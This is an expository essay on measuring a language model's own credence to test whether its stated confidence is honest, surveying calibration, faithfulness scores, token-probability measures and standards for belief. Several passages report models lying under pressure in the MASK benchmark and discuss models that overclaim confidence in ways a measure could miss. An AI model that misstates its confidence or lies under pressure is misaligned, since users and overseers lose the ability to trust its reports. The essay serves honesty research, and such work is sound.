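# Measuring a Language Model's Own Credence to Judge Whether Its Stated Confidence Is Honest

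## How stated confidence, belief and accuracy differ

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. When it answers a question, it can also say how sure it is, either as a number ("90%") or in words ("almost certainly"). Researchers call this the model's stated confidence, or verbalized confidence, and people use it to decide which answers to check. Researchers can compare it with the model's accuracy, meaning how often its answers are right, or with the model's own credence, meaning its degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1.

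Suppose a model answers several hundred history questions of about the same difficulty and states 90% confidence in every answer. Its credence in each answer is 70%, and 60% of the answers are right. Its stated confidence is 30 points higher than its accuracy and 20 points higher than its credence. If the model stated its credence instead, its stated confidence would still be 10 points too high, because its credence is also higher than its accuracy.

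A test of calibration compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Faithfulness is instead tested against a measure of the model's credence, so a model can pass even if neither number matches its chance of being right. Calibration has to be tested on a batch of questions, because a single answer is either right or wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) presents it as an advantage of faithfulness that it can be tested on one answer at a time.

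Now keep the credence and the share of right answers as they are, and let only the statement change:

| Stated confidence | Credence | Share right | Gap to the world | Gap to the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 60% | 30 points too high | 20 points too high |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 10 points too high | none |
| 60% | 70% | 60% | none | 10 points too low |

A model's stated confidence can match both its credence and its accuracy only if its credences are calibrated. Anthropic asks for both in the constitution it publishes for its Claude models: Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence, and should avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has".

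### Why honesty needs the belief-relative standard

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives all-or-nothing definitions. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is honest and undeluded must therefore be truthful. An honest system with false beliefs will sincerely state falsehoods, and a system can also state a truth that it does not believe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) draws the same distinction formally. An answer about a variable is truthful if it equals the variable's actual value, while its honesty depends on the agent's subjective model of the environment. Truthfulness may be too much to require of an agent that does not know everything about its environment.

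A model can be calibrated by luck, without consulting anything like a belief of its own. It might learn that people tend to say "60%" about a certain kind of history question and repeat the figure. If its answers to those questions happen to be right 60% of the time, the model is calibrated on them. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) quote a 2022 warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could achieve calibration just by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street take such warnings as evidence that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally.

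Accuracy and honesty also differ in experiments. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) questioned language models about some 1,500 propositions under two conditions. Neutral questions were meant to reveal what the model believed, and a second prompt gave it a reason to lie. An answer under pressure counted as a lie if it contradicted the neutral answer, and a neutral answer counted as inaccurate if it contradicted the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the same order) but less honest (−0.60). The models are old by now, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they show that a model can score well on accuracy and badly on honesty. The benchmark treats belief as all-or-nothing, however, and its evidence for a belief is another statement by the same model,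 made without the pressure to lie.

Evans and colleagues nonetheless preferred to hold AI systems to truthfulness, which can be checked without a theory of what it means for a machine to believe something. They also noted that if training rewards honesty and also rewards some false statement, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. A similar problem arises in the history example. The model can close its 20-point gap by lowering its stated confidence to 70%, but its credence can also rise to 90%, which would leave it perfectly faithful and still wrong four times in ten. Both outcomes would get the same faithfulness score, so anyone who trains a model on that score also has to monitor calibration.

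Yona and colleagues focus on the gap between a model's stated confidence and its credence. They argue that a model can in principle report how sure it is, because that depends only on its own workings, even though it may have no way of knowing which of its beliefs are false. They call errors made with genuine confidence "honest mistakes". The remedy for those is more knowledge, which would not correct a model that overclaims because it misreports its credence. This difference seems the best practical reason for separating that gap from the one between credence and accuracy.

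Faithfulness is only part of honesty. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) take an example from the linguists Coleman and Kay. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true and she believes it, but she also had a date with him the night before. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues hold that an honest act gives the other person objective reasons for trust, which accurately reporting one's beliefs does not guarantee. They add that the concept of honesty applies only to systems that are appropriate to treat as persons. Someone who doubts that language models qualify can still ask whether a model that states 90% confidence has a credence of only 70%.

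Researchers can judge whether a model's stated confidence is honest only if they can measure the model's own credence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" wherever researchers lack insight into what a model assesses as true. The candidate methods for gaining that insight all depend on how the models work.

### How a language model produces an answer

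A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them in the light of the surrounding text. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations. From the last layer the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits into next-token probabilities, which add up to 1:

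pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

Here xₖ is the logit of token k, pₖ is the probability that token k comes next, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. If there are only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, the one with the higher logit gets a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. Lowering T sharpens the distribution and raising T flattens it, without changing the network.

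The software writes by drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and feeding the longer text back in. Keeling and Street use the question "Who directed Fight Club?", to which the network might supply "David" and then "Fincher". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "David" has a probability of 0.8, and "Fincher" has a probability of 0.9 once "David" is there, the full name has a probability of 0.72. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers and different stated confidences on different runs.

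A base model is a network trained only to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and converse, which produces an instruction-tuned model. This training changes the model's probabilities as well as its conversational style. Yona and colleagues point to growing evidence that base models carry well-calibrated signals of uncertainty and that later training degrades them. A base model and its instruction-tuned version may therefore need separate measurements.

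Many models write out reasoning before they answer. That text becomes input for everything they write after it, so the probability of a particular answer may be low at the start and close to 1 once the reasoning has reached that answer. A credence measured in such a model means little unless the researcher also records where in the text they measured it.

### Four candidate measures of credence

A credence measure is any procedure used to estimate the model's credence. Stated confidence cannot serve as the measure here because its honesty is being tested, which leaves four other candidates.

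A researcher might try to measure a model's credence from token probabilities, by giving it the sentence "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or false?" and reading off the probability of "True" as the next token. Keeling and Street object that this probability attaches to a piece of text, whereas a credence attaches to a proposition, which many pieces of text can express.

One way to estimate a model's credence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. If 95 of 100 answers name Fincher, the model's credence in that answer is estimated at about 95%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure, the rate at which a model's sampled responses do not contradict the assertion. These frequencies change with the temperature, which the user chooses and which is not part of what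 the model believes. Keeling and Street think that sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, would remove that distortion. However, they still find no explanation of why a model's credence should be reflected in the spread of its answers.

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Researchers take the probe's output as the language model's credence. A probe that succeeds shows that the activations carry information about truth, but that information need not belong to a belief. Keeling and Street observe that a probe could succeed just as well by detecting desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

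A model that will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if its answer is right acts as though its credence in that answer were 0.70. The bet shows that credence only if the model's choices consistently favour more money. Many economists regard a credence as only a construct derived from such choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers on language models instead mean a real internal state that causes behaviour, and that a pattern of bets is at most evidence of that state.

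They concluded in 2024 that language models plausibly have credences, though the evidence was inconclusive, and that the usual techniques might fail to track those credences even if they exist. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives some support to that doubt. It applied three estimators of internal confidence to the same stretches of reasoning, across seven models, and the results differed on how faithful the models were. Models may have no single signal of uncertainty that is independent of how it is estimated. The 70% in the history example is assumed, and a real model might yield 70% on one measure and 85% on another. A measure therefore has to meet certain conditions before anyone uses it to conclude that a model is misreporting its confidence.

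### Scoring confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. To calculate it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If half the answers have 90% confidence and half have 60%, and 60% of the answers in each half are correct, the ECE is (0.30 + 0) / 2 = 0.15.

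The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A statement of 90% scores 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. The history model states 90% but is right 60% of the time, so it scores 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it had stated its actual credence of 70%, it would have scored 0.25, and the calibrated 60% would have scored 0.24. Misreporting therefore accounts for 0.08 of the 0.09 difference between the model's score and the calibrated score.

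Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and neither score isolates it. Researchers measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If the right answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher score in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect AUROC is 1 and chance gives 0.5. Yona and colleagues illustrate why calibration is not enough with the standard example of a model that states 0.6 for every answer and is right 60% of the time. It has perfect calibration but no discrimination. In their survey of published results on factual questions, AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated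 model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%, and found that withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct ones.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures whether two scores put the same items in the same order. It runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. If a model states confidences of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 when its credences are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the rank correlation is 1, although the stated confidences are too high by 0.41 on average. Stated confidence can therefore have a high rank correlation with a credence measure and still be grossly overstated.

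In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated confidence with the probabilities the models gave to the answer options, and found only a weak correlation. The average Pearson correlation was 0.17 for instruction-tuned models and 0.12 for base models, a difference just short of statistical significance. The instruction-tuned models were clearly worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29, against 0.19 for base models.

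One way to score faithfulness directly is to take the average gap between the confidence a model conveys and its measured confidence, and subtract it from 1. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) does this for each sentence, measuring conveyed confidence by how decisive the sentence sounds to a human reader. The history model would score 0.80. A plain average gives too high a score to a model that always sounds certain and usually is. If its credence is 1 on ninety answers and 0.3 on the other ten, and it states 100% throughout, it scores 0.93. Eikema and colleagues therefore group the answers by the model's confidence and give each group equal weight, which lowers this model's score to 0.65.

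## What a measure must satisfy to count as a model's credence

A faithfulness score compares a model's stated confidence with a second number. Researchers could compute the score with any second number, so they need a reason to call the one they use the model's credence. Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean it literally when they attribute confidence to a model, that models plausibly have credences, and that the usual techniques might not detect them.

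They defend the literal reading of "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed Fight Club" by ruling out two others. Researchers attribute confidence to models about many things besides tokens, which counts against reading the sentence as shorthand for a fact about which token is likely to come next. The warnings about models that merely imitate a calibrated person count against reading it to mean only that one can get a usefully calibrated 75% out of the model.

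Some researchers do not use "belief" literally. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how sycophancy affects models' reasoning about probability, uses "beliefs" to mean the probabilities a model gives when asked, and does not assume that they correspond to anything inside the model. That definition suits a study of advice to users, but a test of honesty needs a belief that the model could misstate.

When Keeling and Street consider whether models have credences, they set aside what models say about themselves, because a network trained to imitate human text would talk about being sure or unsure whether or not it had credences. They give more weight to an argument based on what models can do. A model can move around a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout, and degrees of belief about the environment would explain this ability. But statistical patterns in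 language might also explain it, and Keeling and Street do not think anyone has shown that credences explain it better.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, conclude that base models generally have no beliefs, but that a model can acquire them through later training that rewards truthfulness. They reason that a belief, unlike something merely imagined, is defective if it is false. A base model's internal states only have to help predict text, so a state that represented the world falsely but predicted text well would not be defective. If this is right, the well-calibrated signals in base models are not credences.

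### From pieces of text to propositions

Keeling and Street's doubts about the techniques are partly about settings. For example, sampling software often draws only from the most probable tokens, and a strict enough cut-off will make a model repeat one answer whatever it believes, but a researcher can disable the cut-off. Their objection that token probabilities attach to text and not to propositions is harder to answer. Hofweber and colleagues start from the same problem and propose a rule for getting from the probabilities of text to the probabilities of propositions.

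Suppose a researcher asks a model "Is it the case that Fincher directed Fight Club?" The model gives a probability of 0.50 to "yes", 0.10 to other ways of agreeing, such as "sure" and "indeed", 0.15 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.25 to everything else. Reading off "yes" alone gives a credence of 0.50, which is too low because it ignores the other ways of agreeing. Adding those gives 0.60. That is still too low, because some of the probability has gone to replies that avoid the question. The rule that Hofweber and colleagues settle on, the Minimal Assent Connection, compares assent with dissent and ignores the rest:

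cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here cr(p) is the credence in proposition p, as(p) is the total probability of all the ways of assenting to it, and ds(p) is the total probability of all the ways of dissenting from it. In the example, the formula gives 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. The same model's credence on the same question is therefore 0.50, 0.60 or 0.80, depending on the rule.

Keeling and Street consider all three rules and reject them. They object to the ratio because the discarded replies include "probably" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the proposition. They see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged replies, because whether a model's hedges match its credence is a separate question. I think this has to be right in principle for a test of honesty, but if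 a model hedges most of the time, the ratio depends on the few replies that remain.

More importantly here, Hofweber and colleagues say that the rule captures only "revealed belief" and will not work for models that have learned to lie. If training has taught a model to overclaim, it may have raised both the model's stated confidence and its probability of "yes", in which case comparing the two would not reveal the overclaiming.

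### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting a model's internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer, as with "Paris is the capital of France". It is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But accuracy alone cannot identify a belief, because the true statements on any list of settled facts share other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy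 fell to between 40% and 60%.

Coherence requires the representation to treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and to handle "and", "or" and "not" consistently. Researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. For example, a model's credences that the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd and that it is even should add up to 1, although nobody knows which it is. Coherence alone doesn't show that a representation is the model's belief, since a representation of what most Westerners believe could pass the same tests.

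A representation is uniform if researchers can decode it in the same way across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity. The direction in activation space that separated true from false statements could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement. A model might track the truth in a different way for each subject, but researchers could not then read its beliefs on a new subject.

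The use requirement is that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher alters the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they represent the sentence as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

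### Internal states or patterns of behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they thought behaviour offered too little evidence. One can offer a model a bet, but it cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care. Their description of models as systems that only output text and do not plan is out of date, now that models write and run code and design experiments. Many philosophers would still look inside models. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes an estimate that most philosophers of mind are probably representationalists, who hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation that plays the right role.

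Representationalism supports using linear probes, provided that researchers also intervene on the activations to check whether they affect the model's output. Token probabilities, answer frequencies and bets are then effects of the belief, and they are good evidence of it only to the extent that nothing else influences them.

Interpretationists hold instead that a system has a belief if one can predict its behaviour well enough by supposing that it is rational and has that belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, adopt this as a working standard without committing to it as a theory of belief. The mathematical basis for this standard is the representation theorem, which lists axioms and proves that behaviour satisfies them exactly when some objective, such as a probability measure together with a utility function, can rationalise it (*Revealed Rationality*,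 2026). In the best-known version, by the statistician Leonard Savage, an agent's preferences determine a unique set of credences.

This view favours choice-implied credence, preferably inferred from many kinds of choice at once. It still allows for a stated confidence to be dishonest, even though stating a confidence is also behaviour. Suppose a model bets, abstains and asks for help as though its credence were 70%, but states 90%. The credence that best explains its behaviour as a whole is close to 70%, which the stated 90% doesn't match.

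One objection to interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs too freely, perhaps even to thermometers. *AI Wellbeing* describes a stricter version, in which predictability is enough for belief only if certain background conditions also hold. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein raises the opposite worry, that language models may not count as having beliefs. Goldstein argues that human irrationality looks like noise or bias in a system that otherwise pursues its goals, whereas token probabilities explain a model's choices better than beliefs and desires do. Examining the model's internals does not resolve this worry, according to Goldstein, because beliefs cause actions by combining with desires, and a network selects its outputs by probability alone.

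Herrmann and Levinstein have a good reply to such arguments. What a system is trained to do does not determine how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and they came to track the truth as a by-product. Experiments can therefore test whether beliefs predict what a model does, and Smolin and Wilder found that they do for the most capable models tested. Both theories require a credence to make a difference to behaviour, so a researcher can use that condition without choosing between them.

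### Whether a model's probabilities obey the axioms

Suppose one of two teams must win a match, and a model gives the first a 60% chance and the second 50%. If it treats those probabilities as fair prices, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first team wins, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the second wins. It will then have spent $1.10 and will get back $1 whichever team wins. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and one exists whenever a set of probabilities violates the axioms of probability.

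Incoherence also reduces accuracy. Hofweber and colleagues cite a 1998 proof by the philosopher James Joyce that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth, whatever turns out to be true. For example, a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain gives squared errors of 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52, whether or not it rains. A credence of 0.5 in each gives a lower total of 0.50.

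Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of future events. They tested whether probabilities added up to 1, whether a model rated an event less likely than a narrower event it included, and whether equivalent descriptions got the same probability. For almost every combination of model and test, more than half of the scenarios produced a violation when each question was asked in a separate chat. The rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B when the questions were asked in one conversation.

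The improvement is weaker evidence of coherent belief than it seems, because in a single conversation the model can see its earlier answers and calculate the next one to fit them. Separate chats are a harder test, but incoherent answers there do not prove that the underlying credences are incoherent. Goldstein gives an example in which a model's probability of answering "yes" is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B, and 0.8 for "A or B", which is coherent if A and B cannot both be true. But a model that always gives its most probable answer will deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B". Researchers should therefore check the credence measure for coherence, as well as the model's answers.

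Credences should also change correctly with evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of having flu, and holds that a test comes back positive for 80% of people with flu and 20% of people without it. After a positive test, Bayes' rule requires a credence of 80%. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models depart from this rule, which they call the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, the benchmark used the models' own priors and likelihoods, so the test measured consistency and did not require the models to be right about the world.

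The results depended on how the models took in the evidence. Some procedures produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. Surprisingly, the heuristic updates often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian ones. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are wrong. In the flu example, a model might move to 90% even though its own figures imply 80%. If the test's real rates are 90% and 10%, then 90% is the right answer and the model's figures were wrong. It is then unclear whether the model's credence is the 80% its other beliefs imply or the 90% it arrives at.

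Coherence can also help in choosing between measures. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced a coefficient that correlates a model's changes of belief with the changes that Bayes' rule predicts. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied it to models' internal beliefs and to the beliefs they stated during strategic interactions. In the early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, although both got worse as play went on. That is some reason to prefer the internal measure. However, the coefficient ignores scale, so a model that always moved its credence half as far as it should would still get a perfect correlation.

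A model's credences can be incoherent and still count as credences. Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a norm that credences ought to meet, not as part of their definition. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) likewise allows that a decision maker can "truthfully" hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities. Even Goldstein thinks that requiring perfect coherence would be too strict, since humans would also fail, and asks how widespread the failures are. Incoherence mainly makes the measurement less precise. If a model's measured credence is 70% in rain and 50% in no rain, its credence in rain could be 70%, or it could be 50%, as inferred from its credence in no rain. A stated confidence of 60% falls between these figures, so it would not be evidence of misreporting.

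### A checklist for the measurer

Before using a measure to judge whether a model's stated confidence is honest, a researcher should check five things.

- The measure and the statement concern the same proposition. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, a credence of 99% that Paris is in France is different from a belief that the chance of it is 99%. A model that says "there is a 50% chance of heads" may be almost certain of that. Similarly, a model asked to name a French city might say "Lyon" only one time in five, and still be sure that Lyon is in France.
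- They concern the same moment. Smolin and Wilder traced about half the variation in reported probabilities for a given case to the reasoning that came before, so the researcher should measure the credence at the point where the model states its confidence.
- The measure is stable under paraphrase. Keeling and Street note that models can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" If rewording moves the measure between 62% and 80%, it cannot show that a stated 75% is dishonest.
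- The measured quantity influences behaviour. Ideally, changing it inside the network changes what the model does. Where that is impossible, it should at least predict choices that the researcher did not use to calculate it.
- The researcher has not fitted the measure to correctness labels, which record whether each answer was right.

### Why fitting a measure to the truth defeats its purpose

The last condition is the easiest to break, because a measure that predicts correctness looks like a good one. Write s for a model's stated confidence, c for its credence, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

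s − y = (s − c) + (c − y)

Here s − c is the reporting error and c − y is the credence error. Suppose a researcher takes some signal from the model and adjusts it until 60% of the answers that score 60% are right, and likewise at every other level. The adjusted measure then equals the outcome on average, whatever the model believed. A researcher who uses it in place of c will find an average credence error of zero and attribute the whole average gap between stated confidence and outcome to reporting error.

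In the history example, a measure fitted to the answers would give 60%, although the model's credence is 70%. The apparent reporting error would then be the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, which is a test of calibration, not faithfulness. If the model states 70%, it reports its credence exactly but looks 10 points overconfident. If it states 60%, it looks honest even though it understates its credence by 10 points.

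Testing the measure on new questions does not solve the problem. If the new questions resemble the old ones, the fit carries over and the measure still shows no error in the model's credences. If they differ, some error may reappear, but the researcher cannot tell whether the model's credence was wrong or the fit failed to transfer.

Milder kinds of fitting cause the same problem to a lesser degree. A researcher might choose the temperature that gives the best calibration, or the wording or network layer with the highest AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so selecting on it does not force the average credence error to zero, but it does favour signals of truth over signals of belief. If a model firmly believes a popular misconception, a faithful measure should give the misconception a high score, which lowers the measure's AUROC. Probes trained on true and false statements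 raise the same concern.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition is compatible with this argument because they ask for accuracy only where there is strong reason to expect true beliefs. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but doesn't assume the same about monetary policy. A researcher can likewise check a measure against facts the model almost certainly knows, and failure there would be a reason to reject the measure. The researcher can then apply it unchanged to harder questions, since adjusting it there would destroy the evidence of false beliefs.

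Fitted scores can still help someone decide which answers to check. That person wants the best available estimate of whether each answer is right and doesn't need to know what the model believed. Keeling and Street similarly distinguish eliciting calibrated probabilities from measuring credences.

Researchers who need to fit a measure of credence can fit it to the model's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder do this, estimating a model's belief from its answers and decisions without using the correct answers. To put the belief on a numerical scale, they assume that the probability a model reports equals its belief on average. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but it sets the average reporting error to zero, just as fitting a measure to the correct answers sets the average credence error to zero. To test honesty, researchers have to set the scale in another way, such as by the odds at which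 the model will accept a bet.

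## Reading credence from token probabilities

A researcher who can see a model's next-token probabilities gets numbers between 0 and 1 without asking the model anything further. The researcher still has to calculate one score for an answer from them, and the common methods give different results even on a single easy question.

### Four ways to compute a score

Take "Who directed Fight Club?" again. A researcher can print the possible answers below the question, label them with letters, and read the probability of each letter as the next token. Dividing by the total for all the letters gives each option a score:

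cᵢ = p(i) / Σⱼ p(j)

Here p(i) is the next-token probability of option i's letter. The result equals a softmax over the letters' logits alone. Suppose A (Fincher) gets 0.60, B gets 0.15, C gets 0.05, and tokens that are not option letters share the remaining 0.20. Fincher's score is then 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

Without printed options, the researcher can multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which gives the sequence likelihood:

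P(a | q) = p(t₁ | q) × p(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × p(t_L | q, t₁, …, t_{L−1})

Here q is the prompt and t₁ to t_L are the L tokens of answer a. With the same token probabilities as before, P(a | q) for "David Fincher" is 0.72. Each extra token multiplies the probability by at most 1, so long answers tend to score low. To correct for this, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, P(a | q)^(1/L), which here is √0.72 ≈ 0.85.

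The last method has the model judge an answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) sampled an answer from a model, showed it back as a "proposed answer", and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. The paper called the probability of the "True" option P(True). *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) has the model reply "True" or "False" instead of a letter. It adds up the probabilities of variants of "True", such as "TRUE", and divides by the total for all variants of "True" and "False". If the "True" tokens get 0.63 and the "False" tokens 0.07, P(True) is 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90. This is the Minimal Assent Connection of Hofweber and colleagues, with only a handful of tokens counting as assent or dissent.

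| Score for "David Fincher" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | √0.72 | 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.90 |

If this model states 85% confidence, it overclaims by 13 points according to the sequence likelihood, underclaims by 5 according to P(True), and is exactly honest according to the length-normalized score.

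### What the scores are probabilities of

The sequence likelihood is the probability that the model, sampling at a temperature of 1, begins its reply with a given sequence of tokens. The score for a lettered option is the probability that the model writes that letter, given that it writes one of the letters. P(True) is likewise the probability that the model answers true, given that it answers either true or false.

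The length-normalized score isn't a probability. If two rival two-token answers each have a likelihood of 0.5, each scores 0.71, and the scores add up to 1.41. Dividing by the total, as Phalod does for multiple-choice questions, makes the scores sum to 1 but doesn't restore the original odds. If two-token options have likelihoods of 0.72 and 0.02, length normalization reduces the first option's share of the total from 97% to 86%. It does this by taking the square root of each likelihood, which has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 2, so the number of tokens acts as the temperature. That number depends on how the vocabulary divides up words. *Under the Influence* (2026), which compares the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, describes a case where "himself" takes two tokens and the other reflexive pronouns take one. Length normalization there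 replaced a bias towards short sentences with a bias that depended on how words were split into tokens.

A model can also word the same answer in several ways, and these wordings divide the probability between them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this problem and illustrated it with "computer" and "PC". If the model begins its reply with "David Fincher" 72% of the time, with "Fincher" 8% of the time and with "It was David Fincher" 6% of the time, it names Fincher in at least 86% of its replies. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define the probability of an answer as this kind of sum, over every string with the same meaning:

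P(meaning k | q) = Σ P(z | q), over all strings z that mean k

Nobody can list all the strings, so they estimate the sum by sampling.

Printing the options largely avoids the problem, and Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial for good calibration, but some probability can still go to other text. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple test of whether this matters. If the probability outside the options is smaller than the difference between the top two, it can't change which option wins. In the Fight Club example, 0.20 lies outside the options and the top two differ by 0.45, so Fincher wins regardless. But judging honesty requires Fincher's actual share, which could be anything from 0.60 to 0.80 depending on where the missing 0.20 belongs.

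### Certainty about the reply and the probability of the event

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and asks a model which side came up. The model replies "heads" and correctly states 50% confidence. If the model always replies "heads" to this question, the token probability of "heads" is close to 1. A researcher who took that probability as the model's credence would conclude that the model had understated its confidence by nearly 50 points.

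Real models behave much like this. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die", and collected five replies to each. They then repeated the prompts with wording such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Both models answered "heads" every time, with a token probability that rounded to 1.0, and specifying a fair coin lowered it only to about 0.999. Both also rolled a 4 every time. GPT-4.1 gave that reply a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 for a fair die, although the chance of rolling a 4 is 0.17. When asked to draw a card at random, DeepSeek-Chat chose the seven of hearts with a probability of 0.994. Yet both models could state the correct odds in separate conversations.

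"Flip a coin" asks a model to make up an outcome, so the reply "heads" isn't a claim about any actual coin. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be almost certain to give a reply without having a high credence in anything the reply describes. It doesn't show that the models had false beliefs about coins. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested models on texts that do describe an event and supply the odds. In one of its problems, as Toney-Wails and Wails recount, Billy draws a marble from a bag of 17 red and 99 blue ones, so "blue" should get a probability of 0.85. The models' probabilities did not match the odds, and they shifted with word choice, word order and how common the words were.

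*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that nobody should expect a match. It distinguishes how often people write something, which reply is best, and how likely an event is. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, only the last of these has to be 60%. Written reports of the tosses might say "heads" more or less often than that, because people don't report everything they see. Text describes bananas as green surprisingly often, for example, presumably because yellow ones need no comment. A model that has to guess the next toss does best by always saying "heads", which is right 60% of the time. If it said "heads" in only 60% of its replies, it would be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

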